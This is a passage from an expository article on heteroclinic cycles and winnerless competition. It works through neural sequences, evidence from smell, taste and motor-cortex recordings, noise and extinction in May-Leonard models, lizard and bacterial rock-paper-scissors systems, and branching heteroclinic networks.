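The formula agrees with a count of closed cycles in which no neuron appears twice. Any k of the N neurons can be arranged in a circle in (k − 1)! different orders, since a cycle has no first member, so there are N!/(k(N − k)!) cycles of length k. For large N, the number of cycles of length N − j is approximately (N − 1)!/j! for j = 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The factors 1/j! add up to e, so the total is approximately e(N − 1)!.

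Five neurons allow 20 cycles of three, 30 of four and 24 of five, for a total of 74, while the formula gives 65. (Cycles of two don't count, because two neurons that can each become active while the other is firing end up firing together.) For ten neurons, the exact count is 1,112,028 and the formula gives about 986,000.

The usual comparison is with a Hopfield network, which stores each memory as an equilibrium and recalls it by settling there from an incomplete or corrupted version. *Heteroclinic networks for brain dynamics*, a review, gives the limit as about 0.14N patterns, beyond which errors in recall become large. That is 140 patterns for 1,000 neurons and only one for ten. (The limit is really meant for large networks.)

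But the Hopfield limit is the number of memories that one fixed set of connections can hold at once, whereas the factorial is the number of cycles that some choice of inhibition could produce. Under the conditions above, each saddle has just one successor, so separate cycles cannot share a neuron. With the inhibition fixed, ten neurons can have at most three separate cycles, and the starting state determines which one the network follows. Selecting one of 1.1 million cycles takes about 20 bits, which the stimulus has to supply by adjusting the 90 coefficients between different neurons. A fairer Hopfield counterpart to the factorial would be the 1,024 on–off patterns that ten neurons can form. The factorial is still much larger, but those patterns would not all count as stored memories.

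Not every possible cycle is usable. Many cycles differ only by the exchange of two neighbours, so the neurons that read the output would have to detect a single reversed pair, which noise in the network may sometimes produce by accident. Long sequences are also harder to stabilise. The review describes a calculation by Bick and Rabinovich (2009), who drew the inhibitory strengths at random within bounds and asked when a stable channel exists. The inhibition that keeps neurons from firing out of turn must exceed the inhibition between successive neurons by a factor that grows with the length of the sequence. Biology limits that factor, so the longest stable sequence has on the order of seven items, about the traditional estimate for human working memory. The agreement is only in order of magnitude, but the limit is clearly much more restrictive than the count of a million sequences for ten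 neurons suggests.

### Evidence from smell and taste

The recordings show that neural activity often passes through reproducible sequences. It is much less certain that saddles produce those sequences, and some of the evidence that fits poorly with this explanation comes from the locust's antennal lobe, where the idea began.

*Dynamical properties and mechanisms of metastability* (Rossi, Budzinski and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Mazor and Laurent presented locusts with odour pulses of various lengths and measured the firing of neurons in the antennal lobe. During pulses longer than two seconds, activity moved from its baseline to an odour-specific steady state that could last a few seconds. The transitions between baseline and steady state carried the most information about the odour.

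The informative part of the response is the transient, as Rabinovich and colleagues would expect. But Buckley and Nowotny (2011) point out in *Transient dynamics between displaced fixed points* that on a closed heteroclinic cycle the neurons would keep taking turns for as long as the odour lasted, whereas they actually stop well before it ends. A heteroclinic channel that ends at a stable equilibrium would agree with the recordings.

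A simpler mechanism would do the same. Buckley and Nowotny reduced a biologically detailed model of the antennal lobe to equations for firing rates, and chose conditions under which these have a single equilibrium that attracts every trajectory. An odour moves the equilibrium, and activity takes an indirect route to the new position, then returns when the odour stops. The model also accounts for the burst of activity released just after the odour ends, and for the way an odour keeps its identity when its strength or duration changes. It contains no chain of saddles. With a channel, activity would slow down near each saddle on its way to the steady state, which Buckley and Nowotny's model gives no reason to expect.

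Taste provides clearer evidence of separate stages. Researchers recorded groups of neurons in the gustatory cortex of rats, the area that responds to taste, and analysed the recordings with hidden Markov models. Such a model assumes that the network switches between a few hidden states, each with its own firing rate for every neuron, and estimates from the spikes which state is present at each moment. An example in *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* (2021) uses nine neurons recorded at once and assigns a moment to a state only if that state's estimated probability is above 0.8.

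*Dynamics of multi-stable states during ongoing and evoked cortical activity* (2015) reports that a taste sends the gustatory cortex through a sequence of such states, each lasting from tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The sequences are highly reliable for a given taste, a finding that *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* (2022) credits to Jones and colleagues (2007), among others. The cortex also passes through sequences of states between tastes, but the order of those states can be random.

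A hidden Markov model returns discrete states whatever data it is fitted to, so the states need independent evidence. Even with that evidence, one cannot tell from the states and their order whether each state is a saddle that the network must leave or an attractor from which something pushes it. Winnerless competition explains the order of the states better than any other feature of the sequence, but that order is also the easiest feature for rival models to reproduce.

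### The hunting mollusc

*Clione limacina* is a marine mollusc that has no visual system and preys on a smaller mollusc. It normally swims with its head up, guided by a gravity organ in which a small stone presses on some of the 9 to 11 receptor neurons. When it meets prey, it swims in loops whose plane changes irregularly, apparently to search the surrounding water. Varona, Rabinovich and colleagues (2002) proposed in *Winnerless competition between sensory neurons generates chaos* that competition among the gravity receptors causes this irregularity.

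Their reasoning starts from two observations. A large neuron that becomes active during hunting excites the receptors, whatever the animal's position. And a nervous system isolated from the body can still produce the irregular signals of a hunt, so the irregularity doesn't depend on the body's movements.

The model has six receptors, each of which inhibits two others. The receptors form two groups of three, and within each group they inhibit one another in a cycle, with a strength of 5 in one group and 2 in the other. Six connections of strength 1.5 join the groups. When the hunting neuron excites all the receptors by different amounts, they take turns in a constant order, but the length of each turn varies irregularly. Varona and colleagues found two positive Lyapunov exponents, 0.016 and 0.004. A Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which a small difference between two trajectories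 grows. At a rate of 0.016, the difference grows by a factor of e about every 63 units of time. The same kind of competition that produces a reproducible sequence can therefore also produce chaos, as it did in Pikovsky and Nepomnyashchy's two coupled habitats.

Varona and colleagues explain the chaos as the interaction of two weakly coupled heteroclinic cycles, but their parameters fit this description only loosely. With equal excitation, the group with strength 5 has a stability ratio of (5 − 1)/(1 − 0) = 4 at each saddle, but the other group's ratio is exactly 1, the borderline case in which closed orbits lie side by side and there is no attracting cycle. The coupling of 1.5 is also not much weaker than the connections of strength 2. They report that the chaos persists over a wide range of strengths, so the result needn't depend on this explanation.

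The link to the animal is more tentative. In recordings, about 30 per cent of receptor pairs had inhibitory connections, whereas the model connects 12 of its 15 pairs, and its designers chose the connection strengths. The model shows that a few competing neurons could generate an irregular search, but it does not establish whether *Clione* uses them for that purpose.

### Rival explanations of the same recordings

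Recanatesi, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues (2022) offer the most detailed alternative in *Metastable attractors explain the variable timing of stable behavioral action sequences*. They trained rats to put their snouts into a port, wait, then move to a second port for water. The rats received more water if they waited for a tone than if they left early. In 33 sessions, the researchers recorded 6 to 20 neurons at a time in the secondary motor cortex, an area involved in planning movements.

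A hidden Markov analysis found about ten patterns of activity per session. Their order was very consistent from trial to trial, and particular patterns reliably began before particular actions, with a median lead of about a tenth of a second. Patterns lasted 0.52 seconds on average, and transitions between them lasted 0.14 seconds. The timing was far less regular than the order, with a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 0.76 for the residence times. To check that the method had not produced the discrete patterns, Recanatesi and colleagues ran a second analysis that does not assume hidden states, and it showed the same abrupt transitions.

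In their model, each pattern is a true attractor, and without noise the network would stay in the first one forever. Transitions depend on fluctuations that many neurons share, which arise in a loop between the cortex and a smaller brain region. These fluctuations determine when the network moves, and the connections direct them from each pattern towards its successor. The model visits the patterns in the wrong order in about 4 per cent of trials. As the model predicted, fluctuations around a pattern in the recordings lie in only a few directions, and these directions are most similar for patterns that follow each other.

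Recanatesi and colleagues also tried the same network without noise. It could produce sequences, but the stays in each state were short and did not vary. Adding independent noise to every neuron made them vary a little, but increasing that noise destroyed the sequence. This is good evidence against the versions they tried, but it doesn't rule out winnerless competition, because they didn't try a heteroclinic channel with shared noise.

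Excitable networks lie between the two accounts. Each state is an attractor, but a small push in the right direction sends the system to the next one. According to *Heteroclinic networks for brain dynamics*, changing a single parameter can turn certain models from excitable to heteroclinic. The required push shrinks to zero, and each attractor becomes a saddle that the system leaves unaided. The review compares this change to the action of substances such as dopamine that adjust the excitability of neurons. If the comparison holds, a brain could use both mechanisms at different times.

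A third possibility is that activity lingers where there is no equilibrium. The equation dx/dt = μ + x² gives an example. When μ is negative, it has two equilibria, one stable and one unstable. They merge when μ reaches zero and vanish when μ is positive, but for small positive μ the motion is still slow near x = 0, where the speed is only μ. Mathematicians call this slow region a ghost of the vanished equilibrium. A trajectory that starts at a large negative x takes a time of about π/√μ to pass through it, or about 31 units if μ = 0.01.

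Rossi and colleagues note that a single ghost delays a trajectory only once unless something brings the trajectory back. Researchers have therefore built cycles of ghosts, in which the exit from each leads to the entrance of the next. These cycles produce long-lived stages in a regular order, even under noise, and may have practical advantages over cycles of saddles. One difference is that the equation limits how long a trajectory can stay near a ghost but not how long it can stay near a saddle.

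### Measurements that separate the explanations

Every account can produce a fixed order, so measurements of timing are more useful for telling them apart. Without noise, progressively longer stays near each state would identify an attracting heteroclinic cycle. But real neurons are noisy, and noise keeps the next neuron's activity from falling below some typical level η. The stays therefore stop lengthening and last about ln(h/η)/λ, where h is the threshold and λ is the growth rate. Simulations in *Heteroclinic Synchronization* (Rabinovich, Huerta and Varona, 2006) confirmed this logarithmic dependence on noise.

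To leave an attractor, by contrast, the system needs noise to carry it over a barrier, and the average wait grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the variance of the noise. Halving the noise amplitude adds about 3.5 units of time to a stay near a saddle if λ is 0.2, but it makes the wait at an attractor about 8,000 times as long if the exponent starts at 3, because the exponent rises to 12. Weak noise barely changes the time a trajectory takes to pass a ghost.

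The spread of the residence times can be measured without changing the noise. For hops over a barrier, the residence times are roughly exponentially distributed, with a coefficient of variation of 1. For a saddle, suppose noise leaves the next neuron's activity normally distributed around zero with standard deviation η. The standard deviation of the residence time is then about 1.11/λ however weak the noise is, and the coefficient of variation is 1.11/(ln(h/η) + 0.64). This is 0.15 if η is a thousandth of the threshold h, and 0.38 if it is a tenth.

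The value of 0.76 in the rats' motor cortex would require η to be almost half the threshold. At that level the approximation fails, and a trajectory would hardly follow a channel anyway. The value therefore favours hops between attractors over a channel with weak noise, but it is not decisive, because pooling patterns with different typical durations also increases the spread. The skewness of the distribution is even less useful. It would be about 1.5 for the saddle and 2 for an exponential distribution, and Recanatesi and colleagues measured 1.60, with a standard deviation across sessions of 0.46.

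Rossi and colleagues describe chaotic systems that switch between two regions without any noise and also have exponentially distributed residence times, so an exponential distribution does not prove that noise is responsible either.

One model has already passed a test of order but failed a test of residence times. The electrical activity of a resting human brain switches between a few patterns across the scalp, known as microstates, about every tenth of a second. According to the review of heteroclinic networks, a noisy network model reproduced the probabilities of the switches but not the durations of the microstates, which included too many very long stays for the model to match. Creaser and colleagues (2021) could match the durations only by adding a hidden node to each state, or another layer that controlled how often the network switched.

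Stimulating the neurons would distinguish a saddle from an attractor better than a longer recording would. Early in a stay, an experimenter could briefly excite the neurons due to fire next. Near a saddle, even a very weak pulse shortens the stay if it exceeds the activity already in those neurons, and each tenfold increase in the pulse shortens the stay by a further ln(10)/λ. In an attractor, the effect of a pulse too weak to cross the barrier soon fades, while a stronger pulse causes an immediate switch.

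## Noise and finite populations: when the cycle persists and when it ends

Without noise, each species in the three-species cycle dominates for about 1.5 times as long as the one before it, because the species due to take over starts out rarer each time. In a real habitat, a species can become only so rare. If stray individuals keep arriving from outside, the rotation continues and the periods of dominance remain limited in length. If nothing can bring back a lost species, the rarest one eventually dies out and the rotation ends.

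### How noise limits the length of a stay

Small random pushes also stop the stays from lengthening. As with noisy neurons, a stay then lasts about ln(1/η)/λ, where λ is the expansion rate and η is the typical size of the noise as a fraction of the threshold. With the three-species rate of 0.2, making the noise a million times weaker, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², only doubles the stay, from about 69 units of time to about 138.

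Stone and Holmes derived estimates of this kind in *Random perturbations of heteroclinic attractors* (1990), for the average time that a system near an attracting cycle takes to return, and illustrated them with simulations of several systems. Their argument was partly heuristic. Bakhtin, in *Exit asymptotics for small diffusion about an unstable equilibrium*, gave it a rigorous basis. Kifer had already proved in 1981 that the time T needed to leave an unstable equilibrium grows like ln(1/ε)/λ as the noise strength ε tends to zero. Bakhtin found the next term:

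T − ln(1/ε)/λ → C − ln|N|/λ,

where N is a random number from the standard normal distribution and C is a constant that depends on the surroundings of the equilibrium and on the side where the system leaves.

The random term doesn't depend on ε, so weaker noise lengthens the stays without making them more variable. With C = 0 and λ = 0.2, half of all stays last between 68 and 75 units when the noise is 10⁻⁶, and between 137 and 144 when it is 10⁻¹². At a noise level of 10⁻⁶, a stay lasts 50% longer than the typical 69 units only if the next species starts out a thousand times rarer than usual, which happens in fewer than one in a thousand stays.

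Ashwin and Postlethwaite (2016), in *Quantifying noisy attractors*, tested the logarithmic law by simulating a thousand escapes at each noise level from an equilibrium with an expansion rate of 0.01. In theory the mean stay should rise by 100 units whenever ln(1/η) rises by 1, and the best fit to the simulations gave 96. They also studied the borderline case in which the equilibrium is about to become stable. There the mean stay is proportional to 1/η, so as noise falls it grows faster than under the logarithmic law for saddles but more slowly than under the exponential law for attractors.

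Eaves and Balmforth (2016), in *Noisy homoclinic pulse dynamics*, argue that noise during the fast excursions away from the saddle affects the time between pulses more than noise near the saddle does. Stone and Holmes had assumed that noise acts mainly near the saddle, where the system moves slowly and spends most of its time. Eaves and Balmforth tested this on one of Stone and Holmes's own examples, an oscillator with a saddle whose outgoing trajectory leads back to the same saddle. With noise only near the saddle, successive pulses were 13.2 units apart on average, close to the 12.6 that Stone and Holmes's formula predicts. The average was about 10.2 both with noise only during the excursions and with noise everywhere. Noise during the excursions shifts the point at which the system re-enters the saddle's neighbourhood, and this shift outweighs the effect of noise inside the neighbourhood.

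The same should hold for the three species. A newcomer that arrives as its predecessor is taking over multiplies a millionfold over the full 69-unit stay, while one that arrives halfway through has time to multiply only a thousandfold. Eaves and Balmforth's correction changes the constant in the formula but not the logarithm.

### Why the order survives when the timing does not

Near saddle 1 noise pushes on species 2 and species 3 alike, but only species 2 can grow there. Species 3 keeps declining between pushes, so noise of 10⁻⁶ leaves its density fluctuating at around 10⁻⁶ of the threshold. To take over out of turn, species 3 would need a fluctuation hundreds of thousands of times larger than the typical one. Noise therefore affects when species 1 gives way but has practically no chance of changing which species replaces it. (A saddle with two possible successors is another matter, since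 noise then helps to choose between them.)

Bakhtin (2010), in *Noisy heteroclinic networks*, proved a general version of this. As the noise tends to zero, with time measured in units of ln(1/ε), the motion approaches a process that stays at one saddle for a time, jumps along a heteroclinic connection to another, and so on.

The length of one stay has almost no effect on the length of the next. If a stay begins with the next species at 10⁻⁶ of the threshold, the passage rule implies that the species dying out falls to about (10⁻⁶)^1.5 = 10⁻⁹ by the end of the stay. This is a thousandth of the noise level, so the length of the following stay depends almost entirely on fresh noise. The deviations in stay length therefore add up like the steps of a random walk. Each has a standard deviation of about 5.6 units, so after some 150 stays the accumulated error is about as long as a stay. An observer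 could still predict with confidence which species comes next, but not which will be dominant at a given time.

In Bakhtin's theorem about a single equilibrium, noise sends the system off in either of two opposite directions with equal probability. This makes no difference for densities, because a density cannot be negative and any arrival increases it. It is also harmless in rotating convection, where the opposite direction leads to the same set of rolls shifted sideways. But if the route through a heteroclinic channel continues on only one side of a saddle, noise strong enough to control the timing would also push about half of the trajectories off the route. Such a channel is reliable only if trajectories pass far enough to the correct side of the saddle that the noise cannot move them across.

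### Disturbances that cannot bring a species back

Good and bad seasons raise and lower growth rates. Growth multiplies the existing density, so an absent species stays absent. These disturbances don't stop the stays from lengthening. The logarithm of a rare species' density rises by 0.2 per unit of time on average, while independent fluctuations around that trend grow only with the square root of time. The trend therefore dominates over a long enough stay, and the next stay is again about 1.5 times as long.

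In a finite population, chance also affects each birth and death. This noise cannot bring back an extinct species either, but it can drive one extinct. May and Leonard saw the problem in their original paper. Barendregt and Thomas (2021), in *Heteroclinic cycling and extinction in May-Leonard models with demographic stochasticity*, quote them calling the model's behaviour biologically "nonsense". Animals come in whole numbers, so only one species would remain after a few rounds of the cycle.

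With coefficients of 1.3 and 0.8 it may not take even one full round. If the habitat supports a million individuals of one species, the threshold of 0.1 corresponds to 100,000. The passage rule then gives the following numbers for the next species at the start of each stay:

| Stay | Next species as a fraction of the threshold | Individuals, habitat for a million | Individuals, habitat for a billion |
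|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Second | about 1/32,000 | 3 | 3,200 |
| Third | about 1/5,600,000 | 0.02 | 18 |
| Fourth | about 1/13,000,000,000 | 0.000008 | 0.008 |

A species with only three individuals is already in danger of extinction. In the simpler of Barendregt and Thomas's two ecological models, a rare individual of the species due to take over reproduces at a rate of 1 and dies from competition with the dominant species at a rate of 0.8. One such individual's line dies out with probability 0.8, so all three lines die out with probability 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. If the species survives this stay, the next species in the cycle should number about a fiftieth of an individual at the start of the third stay, so it is almost certainly extinct by then. A habitat a thousand times as large postpones the end of the cycle by one stay.

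Once one species dies out, the sole survivor is the species it would have displaced. For example, if species 1 disappears while species 2 is dominant, species 3 still displaces species 2, but nothing can then displace species 3. Barendregt and Thomas found the same pattern in a million simulated runs with a capacity of 30 individuals and the coefficients 1.3 and 0.8. From equal starting numbers, each species was equally likely to die out first. The weaker of the remaining two was then much more likely to die out next, though chance sometimes reversed the outcome in so small a population.

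Whether the last surviving species persists depends on its separate birth and death rates, which the density equations combine into a net growth rate. A net rate of 1 could mean one birth and no natural deaths per head, or three births and two deaths. Barendregt and Thomas proved that without natural deaths the last species persists forever, because only competition kills and the last individual has no competitors. With natural deaths, chance fluctuations eventually eliminate the survivor too, so the only long-run outcome is an empty habitat. In one simulated run with a capacity of 30, all three species were gone by time 200. In comparable single-species models, the average time to extinction grows exponentially with population size, so the survivor's extinction may not matter in practice for a large population.

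In a closed, finite population, therefore, the cycle is temporary, and the community eventually has one species or none. This is true even if the heteroclinic cycle attracts nearly every mixture in the density equations and a simulation of individuals follows it closely for a while.

### Populations that can start again from nothing

Barendregt and Thomas's third model has three pools of neurons, based on the circuit that drives feeding movements in the sea slug *Aplysia californica*. The pools inhibit one another in a circle. Neurons that fall silent remain in their pool, and a silent neuron occasionally becomes active by itself, at a rate μ. This spontaneous activity has the same effect as immigration in an ecological model, so the rotation never ends.

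The length of each stay now depends on Ω, the number of cells in a pool. In very large pools a few cells are always active, and the pools follow a limit cycle with long stays. When pools are small, the next one may be silent at the start of a stay, and it cannot take over until one of its cells becomes active. This first activation occurs at a rate of Ωμ and the takeover that follows is quick, so an average round of three stays lasts about 3/(Ωμ). With 100 cells per pool and μ = 10⁻⁵, a round lasts about 3,000 units of time, or 1,000 per stay, whereas the logarithmic rule would give only about ln(100,000) ≈ 12 per stay. Larger pools make the rhythm faster, up to the limit set by the density equations.

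Waiting for a first activation also makes the stays much more variable. Each wait is exponentially distributed, so its standard deviation equals its mean, and a round of three waits has a coefficient of variation of 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. Barendregt and Thomas's simulations stayed near this value over a wide range of Ω and μ. This weakens one argument about neural recordings. A coefficient of variation of 0.76, as in the rats' motor cortex, is too large for a saddle with weak continuous noise, but small pools that sometimes fall completely silent could produce it without any attractors in the density equations. At the level of individual cells, though, saddles and attractors are harder to distinguish, because a state that persists until a rare event ends it behaves very much like an attractor.

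The ecological counterpart is an island that immigrants seldom reach. If the island holds a million individuals and the next species in the cycle is missing, the dominant species stays dominant until an immigrant of the missing species arrives and leaves surviving descendants. Those descendants then need roughly another 50 to 60 time units to reach the threshold. With steady immigration, the species replace one another at fairly regular intervals, which become irregular when immigrants are rare, although the order stays the same.

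### Lizards

The best-known field example is the side-blotched lizard of western North America, whose males come in three colours. Orange-throated males dominate blue ones and hold large territories with many females. Yellow-throated males hold no territory and sneak onto other males' territories, which works well against orange males because their territories are so large. Blue-throated males guard their females closely and keep yellow males away. Sinervo and Lively recognised this as a game of rock-paper-scissors. In *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (1996), they fitted a model from evolutionary game theory with parameters estimated in the field.

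*The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (Corl, Guzman and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed the main pattern, reporting that each type does well when one of its competitors is common and badly when the other is, and that the frequencies of the three types cycle over the years. This is good evidence of cyclic dominance, but for a heteroclinic cycle the population would also have to come close to each single-colour state in turn, and a colour that disappeared would have to stay absent.

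Genetic evidence now makes the second requirement very doubtful. Biologists had long assumed that one gene with three variants produced the three colours. Corl and colleagues compared the genomes of 44 orange and 45 blue males and found one region that separated them, next to a gene involved in making both pigments and several neurotransmitters. The region has two very different versions. All 44 orange males had two copies of the orange version, and 42 of the 45 blue males had at least one copy of the blue version. Yellow males had no version of their own. Corl and colleagues estimate that about 91 per cent of yellow males carry the blue version, and propose that a male with this version turns blue if he wins a territory and yellow if he fails. Fourteen years of field surveys supported this explanation over the older one. If it is correct, blue and yellow males should become common in the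 same years, whereas a gene with three variants would make each colour increase at the expense of the other two.

Yellow males can therefore reappear in a population that has none, as long as some lizards carry the blue version. Orange males can also reappear, because 33 of the 45 blue males carried one hidden copy of the orange version, and when two such carriers breed, a quarter of their offspring on average inherit two copies. Since an absent colour can return, the condition that protects the connections in the three-species model fails here. The same feature helps the colours last. In simulations by Corl and colleagues, rock-paper-scissors competition preserved the variety of colours better with two genetic versions and flexible development than with three versions.

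### Bacteria in flasks, on plates and in mice

The colicin-producing strains of *E. coli* offer a more controlled test, because an experimenter can mix them or leave them in place. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Biodiversity in Spatial Rock-Paper-Scissors Games* bases its model on this system, which Kerr and colleagues studied in 2002. They grew a producer, a sensitive and a resistant strain together in three environments and moved a sample to fresh medium every 24 hours. The first environment was a shaken flask. The second was an agar plate, which they pressed onto velvet to transfer the cells with their spatial pattern intact. The third was also an agar plate, but they pressed it onto the velvet several times at different angles to scramble the pattern.

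The experiment ran for a week, or about 66 bacterial generations, with three replicates of each treatment. On the undisturbed plates, all three strains remained abundant. In the flasks, the sensitive and producer strains fell below the level of detection, leaving only the resistant strain. The scrambled plates gave nearly the same result as the flasks, so the losses came from mixing rather than from the liquid. Photographs of the undisturbed plates showed patches of resistant cells advancing on producers, and producers advancing on sensitive cells. Any advance of sensitive cells on resistant ones was not visible because the two strains grow to similar densities, but the sensitive strain could hardly have remained abundant without it.

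The outcome in the flasks matched the rule for which strain survives. In the well-mixed version of the simulation, the toxin first eliminated the sensitive strain. That was the only strain able to displace the resistant one, which then outgrew the producers and won. In separate contests in liquid, resistant cells went through 1.91 times as many doublings in a day as producers but only 0.59 times as many as sensitive cells.

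Neither outcome was a heteroclinic cycle. On the plates, no strain came close to taking over the whole surface, so the community stayed far from every single-strain state while dominance rotated from place to place. In the flasks, there were two displacements and then no more. A heteroclinic cycle seems to be impossible there because a few producers cannot invade a mixed culture of sensitive cells. In the simulation, sensitive cells alone die with a probability of 1/4 per update and settle at a density that leaves a quarter of the sites empty. A few producers added to them would each reproduce at a rate of 1/4 but die at a rate of 1/3, and they are too scarce for their toxin to make room. The resistant strain, with a death rate of 10/32, cannot invade either. The state with only sensitive cells is therefore an attractor, and no connection leads from it to the producers.

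Space preserves the strains for much the same reason that immigration does. Different parts of the plate are at different stages of the rotation, so a strain that has vanished from one spot soon returns from a neighbouring one. If the cells move about too much, the whole population rotates in sync, and a lost strain has no neighbouring patch to return from. In *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games*, Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007) found in a spatial model that all three species persist in moving spirals below a critical mobility, while one species takes over the whole habitat above it. Their result concerns the survival of cyclic dominance, not the approach to a heteroclinic cycle, because no species is rare in the habitat as a whole while the spirals last.

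A living host mixes bacteria to a degree somewhere between a plate and a flask. In 2004 Kirkup and Riley reported signs of the same three-way competition between *E. coli* strains in the intestines of mice. Blackman noted in a news article on the study, *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors*, that other researchers were not yet convinced. Even if the finding is right, successive replacement of one strain by another would establish only cyclic dominance.

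A laboratory test for a noisy heteroclinic cycle would need a well-mixed culture of three strains, each able to invade the next from very small numbers, and a small, controlled inflow of all three that keeps every strain present at all times. Each tenfold reduction in the inflow should then lengthen every stay by ln(10)/λ, or 11.5 time units for a growth rate λ of 0.2, until so few newcomers arrive that the length of each stay becomes random.

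## Branching networks and designed sequences

In the three-species cycle, each species has only one possible successor, but adding a fourth species can give species 2 a second. Suppose species 4, like species 3, can invade a habitat full of species 2 and later gives way to species 1. Suppose also that species 3 and species 4 cannot invade each other. The community can then cycle through 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 4. The two cycles share the connection from saddle 1 to saddle 2 and branch at saddle 2. Kirk and Silber analysed this heteroclinic network in 1994, and it remains one of the best-studied examples of branching.

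### The race at the shared saddle

While species 2 dominates, species 3 and species 4 both grow exponentially, and whichever reaches the threshold density first takes over. Suppose species 3 grows at a rate of 0.2 and species 4 at 0.1, and let r₃ and r₄ be their densities at the start of this period, as fractions of the threshold. Species 3 takes a time of ln(1/r₃)/0.2 to reach the threshold and species 4 takes ln(1/r₄)/0.1, so species 4 takes over only if r₄ is greater than √r₃. If species 3 starts at one millionth of the threshold, species 4 has to start above one thousandth.

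The possible starting densities can be plotted in a small square, with r₃ on the horizontal axis and r₄ on the vertical axis. Species 4 wins where r₃ is less than r₄². This is a thin region along the vertical axis, called a cusp, that narrows to a point at the corner where both species are absent. It takes up a fraction s/3 of a square of side s, which is 0.33 per cent for s = 0.01 and 0.033 per cent for s = 0.001. The share of starting states that lead to species 4 therefore shrinks as the community passes closer to the shared connection.

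Podvigina and Ashwin devised a measure of this, the stability index, in *On local attraction properties and a stability index for heteroclinic connections*. For a ball of radius ε around a point on a cycle, Σ is the share of the ball's volume from which trajectories converge to the cycle. If Σ tends to 1 as the ball shrinks, the remaining share, 1 − Σ, typically shrinks like a power of ε, and the index is the exponent. If Σ tends to 0, the index is minus the exponent with which Σ itself shrinks. An index of +∞ means the cycle attracts practically everything in a small enough ball, and −∞ means it attracts practically nothing. The index is the same at every point along a trajectory, so each connection in a cycle has a single index.

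On the shared connection, the ratio of the faster growth rate to the slower one determines the index. In *Stability in simple heteroclinic networks in ℝ⁴*, Castro and Lohse (2014) found that if both cycles attract some of their surroundings, the index is this ratio minus 1 for the cycle through the faster-growing species and the negative of that for the other cycle. For rates of 0.2 and 0.1, the indices are +1 and −1, which agrees with the sliver's share of s/3.

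### Which cycle wins in the long run

One race does not determine which cycle the community ends up on, because species 4 may gain ground while the community cycles through species 1, 2 and 3. Castro and colleagues simulated a case with the rates in this table. The passage rule gives the length of each stay, relative to the stay at saddle 1.

| Dominant species | Length of stay | Growth rate of species 4 | Change in the logarithm of species 4's density |
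|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 1.25 | +1.9 | +2.38 |
| 3 | 1.43 | −0.7 | −1.00 |

Species 4 declines at two of the three saddles but grows over the full round, by a factor of about e^0.475 for each unit of time spent at saddle 1. If that stay lasts 10 units, species 4 becomes about e^4.75 ≈ 116 times as common by the end of the round, and it grows by a larger factor in later rounds because the stays lengthen. In the simulation, the community cycled through 1, 2, 3 three times and then switched to 1, 2, 4.

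It never switches back. Kirk and Silber showed that trajectories may pass from one cycle to the other but that no choice of rates allows both switches. A comparison of two ratios explains why. Species 4 takes over only if it ends one stay at saddle 2 below the threshold and the next above it. Between those stays it declines at saddles 3 and 1, so its growth at saddle 2 must more than offset its decline at saddle 1. Let c₃ and c₄ be the rates at which species 3 and species 4 decline at saddle 1, and e₃ and e₄ their growth rates at saddle 2. On the round through species 3, the stay at saddle 2 is c₃/e₃ times as long as the stay at saddle 1. Per unit of time at saddle 1, species 4 therefore grows by e₄c₃/e₃ at saddle 2. This must exceed c₄, so c₃/e₃ must exceed c₄/e₄. A switch in the other direction requires the opposite. In the simulated case c₃/e₃ is 1.25 and c₄/e₄ is 0.47.

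According to *Switching in heteroclinic networks* (2015), the trajectories of any larger network that contains this one cannot follow every possible sequence of turns.

These results show that a cycle can be an attractor in Milnor's sense without being asymptotically stable. In the simulated case, nearly every trajectory that starts near the cycle 1, 2, 4 converges to it, so the cycle is a Milnor attractor. But some trajectories that start arbitrarily close to it first make a few rounds of the other cycle, so it is not asymptotically stable. With other rates, no switching occurs, and both cycles are Milnor attractors with separate basins.

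The network can have stronger attraction than either of its cycles. Suppose species 3 grows faster than species 4 at saddle 2, but the community later switches to the cycle through species 4. Near the shared connection, most trajectories then turn towards saddle 3 first, but almost none stay near the cycle through species 3. They eventually approach the cycle through species 4, whose index is negative if one counts only trajectories that stay close to it throughout. Nearly all of them are always close to one cycle or the other, and Castro and Lohse found that the index of the whole network is positive on every connection.

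Yet no trajectory keeps visiting the whole network. Castro and colleagues therefore propose a further concept, visibility. A set is visible if nearby trajectories, perhaps after an initial detour, keep returning to every part of it. The Kirk–Silber network is never visible, no matter how strongly it attracts.

Some species may fail to persist even when the network connecting all of them is asymptotically stable. Castro and colleagues simulated five species, each of which displaces two others and gives way to the remaining two. For the rates they chose, the network that connects all five is asymptotically stable, but in one run only three species persisted. When they reduced just one of the decay rates, from 2.7 to 1.8, the community kept visiting all five single-species states in a repeating pattern. With a third set of rates, the order had no apparent pattern.

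### From a graph to equations

The four-species network can also be built to order. Ashwin and Postlethwaite (2013), in *On designing heteroclinic networks from graphs*, start from a directed graph, a set of states with arrows between them, and write down equations whose trajectories follow the arrows. Their simplest method gives each state a variable, which can be read as the density of a species:

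dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ(1 − Σᵢyᵢ + Σᵢaᵢⱼyᵢ).

(They use the square roots of these densities as variables, which changes only the time scale.) The number aᵢⱼ is the growth rate of a few newcomers of species j when species i fills the habitat. The designer makes it positive if the graph has an arrow from i to j and negative if it does not, and sets aᵢᵢ to zero.

For the Kirk–Silber graph, one can reuse the three-species rates of 0.2 and −0.3:

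| Dominant species | Growth rate of 1 | Growth rate of 2 | Growth rate of 3 | Growth rate of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Each column gives one equation. The last column, for example, becomes

dy₄/dt = y₄(1 − y₄ − 1.3y₁ − 0.8y₂ − 1.3y₃),

which has the same form as the equations of May and Leonard.

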